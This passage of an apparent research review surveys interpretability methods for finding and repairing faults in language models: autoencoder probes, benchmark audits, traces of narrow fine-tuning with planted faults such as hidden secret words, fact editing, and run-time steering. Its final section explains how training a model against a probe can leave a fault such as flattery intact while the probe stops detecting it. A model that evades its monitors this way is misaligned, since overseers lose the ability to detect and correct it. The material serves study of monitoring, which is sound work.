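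Autoencoders did seem to find problems in datasets, though in one example an ordinary logistic regression probe would have revealed the same problem. In a task that required telling human text from ChatGPT's, a single autoencoder concept scored 0.82, yet it was mainly active on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often, while the human texts more often ended in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style. When they ran the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too was most active on punctuation.

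The other apparent success was finding mislabelled sentences in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A concept for ungrammatical text was active on many sentences labelled "grammatical", and most of these did contain errors. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three large language models differed from 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also found mislabelled sentences. The single concept was more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences with disputed labels but about equally accurate over the whole test set, so it must have been less accurate on the sentences with undisputed labels.

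A third advantage shrank when the researchers improved the comparison. Autoencoder probes that used every token in a text beat ordinary probes that used only the last token on 19.6% of 60 tasks. When the ordinary probes could also use every token, through a small attention layer, the figure fell to 8.7%.

### Benchmarks for the autoencoders themselves

A natural response to these results is to build better autoencoders, but that requires a reliable way to compare them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite, and two failed basic checks. The first, Spurious Correlation Removal, trains a deliberately biased probe, ablates the concepts most closely tied to the bias, and measures how much of the bias disappears. The second, Targeted Probe Perturbation, ablates the concepts that matter most to one probe and checks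 whether other probes keep working.

When these tests ablated 500 concepts, both scores fell as an autoencoder was trained longer, as if training made it worse. Chanin also generated artificial activations from a known dictionary, to have a correct answer to compare against. An autoencoder with that exact dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones on the bias test at its usual setting.

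Other measures were sound but too noisy to separate similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and on several measures a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds. The most reliable measure was a probing test based on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. But a good score on it shows only that an autoencoder works well for probing, and ordinary probes usually work better.

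In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an autoencoder's good score depends on learning. They trained autoencoders with one part kept at or near its random starting values. These scored 0.87 on an automated test of how interpretable the concepts are, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on controlled edits of a model's answers. The remaining parts still learned, and in one version the dictionary directions could also move until their cosine similarity to the starting direction fell to 0.8, which leaves room for a substantial learned component. Still, a sensible label and a good benchmark score are weak evidence that a concept plays a part in the model's own computation.

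The same study tested autoencoders on artificial data in which some features were common and most were rare. Three of four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. Nearly all the features they found were the most frequent ones. This matters for finding gaps because the blind-spot and competency-gap methods depend on a dictionary that includes rare concepts, which an autoencoder is most likely to miss.

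### The case for using autoencoders to find unknown faults

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give autoencoders lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that the negative results on autoencoders all concern concepts named in advance. A researcher who wants to detect basketball players or make a model more flattering can train a probe or write a prompt. These methods don't help a researcher who doesn't know what to look for, but an autoencoder can, because it provides a list of candidate concepts to search.

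They cite a study of which features of news headlines predict how many readers respond. Hypotheses from an autoencoder were statistically significant more often than those from a language model, topic models or word counts, and human raters found them more helpful. In another study they cite, researchers used autoencoders to find that human preference data often favoured toxic answers.

Their argument also explains why an unreliable concept can still be useful. After using the autoencoder to form the hypothesis that toxic answers win, a researcher can test it by labelling the answers directly and counting the wins, without using the activations again. A false hypothesis then wastes some time but does not end up in the conclusion. Steering or monitoring a model involves no such separate check, so errors in the concept directly affect the result.

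The two dataset problems that Kantamneni and colleagues found fit this argument fairly well. The researchers noticed both while examining autoencoder concepts, and only afterwards showed that logistic regression could reveal them. A punctuation effect is easier to recognise in a probe's output when you already know it is there. A fair test would give two groups of analysts the same faulty datasets, provide only one group with an autoencoder, and count the faults each group found.

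### Planted faults that are too easy to find

Such a test needs faults with a known cause, and researchers usually create them by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this makes the faults unusually visible. They examined 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as bad advice about baking cakes, and six had learned harmful advice. Another six had been trained to hide a secret word in a game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

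The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts that had nothing to do with the planted fault. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they averaged the difference between the activations in the middle layer:

*δ*_j = mean of (*h*_j after fine-tuning − *h*_j before)

When the researchers converted these averages into words, the results for the baking model included "culinary". When they added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations, it wrote about cakes in reply to unrelated requests. This suggests that fine-tuning changed more than the model's behaviour on cakes.

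To measure how informative the traces were, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what a model had learned. With the traces and five questions to the model, the agent identified at least the general subject of what the model had learned in 91% of cases. An agent without the traces did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. Another language model marked the answers against a description of the true fault.

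The likely cause is overfitting. Every training example for the baking model is about baking, so the network can reduce its loss by representing baking whatever the input. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the activation along *δ* with its value from the original model. All three models they tested then predicted the fine-tuning texts less well, and two of them predicted unrelated texts better.

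Mixing ordinary web text into the training data removed most of the trace. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 about the false facts reduced it substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The mixture also weakened the planted facts, especially in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, so a researcher has to check that the fault is still there. Training on fewer examples similarly weakened both the trace and the planted facts. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

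A method that finds faults planted through narrow training may therefore be detecting that narrowness. The effect is probably weaker in the goblin test, where only about 5% of the examples contained the planted trait.

### Locating a fact and changing it

An intervention can show where a model processes something without showing where a repair would work best. The classic example concerns facts. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns:

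tracing effect = (*p*_restored − *p*_noised) / (*p*_original − *p*_noised)

If restoring some layers brings the probability back to 0.462, the effect is 0.461 / 0.922, or one half.

ROME replaces a fact by changing one weight matrix in a feed-forward layer, and its designers used such results to choose which layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this choice on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each fact, it compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

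These percentages need careful interpretation because edits succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. The high success rate is still the important result, because edits worked even in layers where tracing had found almost nothing. One likely reason is that every layer adds to the same running total, so a strong new contribution from one layer can outweigh the old fact, whichever layer it came from. Hase and colleagues also found little connection between tracing results and editing success with other editing methods and models. Tracing predicted success somewhat better in a task they designed to resemble tracing, but choosing one good layer for all facts still worked better than using tracing to choose a layer for each fact.

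Later studies have found that how well tracing predicts where editing will succeed depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that write by filling in masked tokens over several steps. The correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream worked in a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested.

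Other replies concern what a developer should locate. *From Latents to Wires* (2026) argues for editing the components that produce the unwanted output at inference time, rather than the place where tracing finds a stored fact. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) accepts that tracing alone doesn't determine the best edit and combines it with tests that transplant weights. The layers selected this way were important for making a model forget one person's identity without damaging the rest. Removal may also be easier than replacement. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating selected attention heads can remove a particular ability without writing anything new into the weights.

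Zavattari and colleagues compared a targeted and an untargeted edit to correct the needless questions. Both edits trained the model on the same corrections with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights. The targeted edit was limited to the layers where their intervention had worked. In Qwen2.5-3B, it met every criterion on three resampled datasets, while the untargeted edit each time changed behaviour that it should have preserved. The untargeted edit did better in three other model families. In Phi-4, the result changed between repetitions.

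The researchers wrote down a rule, based on the geometry of the activations, to predict in advance which models would benefit from a targeted edit. The rule failed on the first new model family. They revised it, again in advance, and the revised rule also failed, so they stopped rather than fit a third rule to the same five results. If they had devised the rule after seeing all five, it would probably have looked like a discovery.

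### Eight attention heads and one pair of numbers

Sandoval (2025) makes a much stronger claim for targeted repair in the preprint *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, which examines why Llama 3.1 8B answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. The error depended on the prompt format. The model was always wrong when the question came between "Q:" and "A:", and always right when the question was followed only by "Answer:".

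Sandoval copied activations from the correct run into the faulty one. Copying whole layers produced gibberish, but copying only the output of the attention heads in layer 10 corrected the answer. Copying in the other direction made the correct prompt fail. According to the preprint, copying any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads in that layer is enough to correct the answer, but seven are too few, and odd-numbered heads never work.

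The preprint reports more than 3,000 trials and, for the main repair, 1,000 successes out of 1,000. But the model always picked the most probable token, so repeating a prompt repeated the same calculation. A thousand identical successes therefore provide about as much evidence as one, and the stated confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% is not meaningful. The chat format's 95% error rate is also hard to explain, because repeated deterministic runs should fail either always or never.

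The strength of the evidence depends on the number of different cases, which is very small. Only two of the five pairs of numbers produced the error. The repair worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but not for 10.9 and 10.11, a success rate of 50%. The 80% reported in the text apparently includes three pairs that never needed a repair.

The claim about the heads has other problems. Sandoval describes testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each. That would be 131,070 combinations and more than 6.5 million runs, which is hard to reconcile with the four to five hours of computing reported in the preprint. According to one figure caption, single even heads succeeded every time, which contradicts the reported minimum of eight. Nothing in the architecture distinguishes even-numbered from odd-numbered heads, so a strict division between them would need strong evidence.

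Sandoval tested the repair in one model and calls for wider validation. A table for other models gives their error rates but does not show whether the repair works in them. Anyone replicating the result will also have to work out which prompt format causes the error, because an appendix lists the "Q:" format as the one that works. The preprint links to its code, but the address for its stored activations contains the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME". An independent test should use many pairs of numbers, several wordings, and random sets of eight heads as a control. For a user who only needs the right answer, changing the prompt is simpler than patching the heads.

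### What each kind of repair costs

Repairs differ in how much training they require and in whether the change stays with the model.

| Repair | Example | Cost | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New architecture | A gate on the attention output | Training a new model | For every model with the new design |
| Auxiliary loss | Predicting running sums in multiplication | Known intermediate values and a training run | In the weights |
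| Removing or adding data | Deleting preference pairs, adding labelled images | Finding the examples and repeating a stage of training | In the weights, unless later training reverses it |
| Targeted weight edit | ROME, or LoRA in a few layers | A short calculation or training run | In the weights, unless later training reverses it |
| Activation change at run time | Steering away from a needless question | Extra computation on every use | Only while the program applies it |

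A new architecture is worth the effort when the fault affects every model with the old design, as the droplets in StyleGAN's images did. It is also worth the effort when the size of a network's memory sets a limit that no change to the data could raise. Adding an auxiliary loss takes less work, but someone must know which intermediate value the network should compute, which is easy for multiplication and much harder for giving honest advice.

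Changing the training data suits faults that come from particular examples, and it doesn't require changing the network. The main risk is that the model loses other abilities, as LLaVA did. A small weight edit can be much quicker, but results were mixed across the five model families, so a developer has to test each model separately.

A change at run time is the easiest to try and to withdraw. Zavattari and colleagues changed the activation only when one probe indicated that the request was clear and the other that the model was about to ask. They measured success by the work left for a simulated supervisor:

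burden = (*W* + 2*I*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of requests, *W* is how many the supervisor watches, and *I* is how many of those need a correction. If the supervisor watches 40 requests out of 100 and corrects 30, the burden is (40 + 2 × 30) / 100 = 1. If only five need correcting after the repair, the burden falls to 0.5. The method removed most of the burden in three repetitions, with 95% intervals from 59–94% to 71–94%, and the model still asked questions when necessary. Adding an instruction to the prompt increased the burden every time, though it would have taken even less effort.

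The repair disappears if someone runs the same weights without the extra program. A company that runs the model on its own servers can accept this, but a developer who publishes the model for download cannot ensure that users will apply the repair.

### Using the measure as a training target

Once a probe detects a fault, a developer may want to train the model to lower the probe's reading. The new training target would be

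*L* = *L*_task + *λ* · (*w* · *h*)²

where *w* is the probe's direction and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The difficulty is that a network can lower the reading without losing the fault.

Suppose a network has two activations and flatters the user with strength 2 · *h*₁ + 0 · *h*₂. On one prompt, *h* is (1, 0), so the strength is 2, and a probe with *w* = (1, 0) detects it. Training with the penalty could move *h* to (0, 0), which ends the flattery. It could also move *h* to (0, 1) and change the output weights to 0 and 2. The probe's output is zero in both cases, but in the second the flattery still has strength 2. If the rest of the training data rewards flattery, the second solution has the lower total loss, so training will tend towards it.

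Two related experiments suggest that networks can adapt in this way. The refusal direction weakened when Bhalla and colleagues steered along it during training. Minder and colleagues tried removing chosen concepts from the activations during fine-tuning, but this did little to reduce the traces of narrow training. Both experiments are only indirect evidence, because neither penalised a probe's reading directly.

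The auxiliary loss for multiplication carries less of this risk because it rewards the network for computing a running sum that it needs for a correct answer. A network could still compute the sum and ignore it, but this one's 99% accuracy showed that it did not. Using a probe to select training data is also safer than penalising the probe's reading, because the scores are fixed before training starts and the network cannot change them. Some of the risk returns if a developer trains many versions and keeps the one with the lowest reading, since this favours any version whose fault the probe misses.

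A developer who does train on an internal measure needs at least one other test that is not used for training or for choosing between versions. The most direct test is to count how often the model flatters people in new conversations. Training a new probe on fresh examples can also help. In the small network, the old probe reads zero after the flattery has moved to *h*₂, but a new probe would detect it there.
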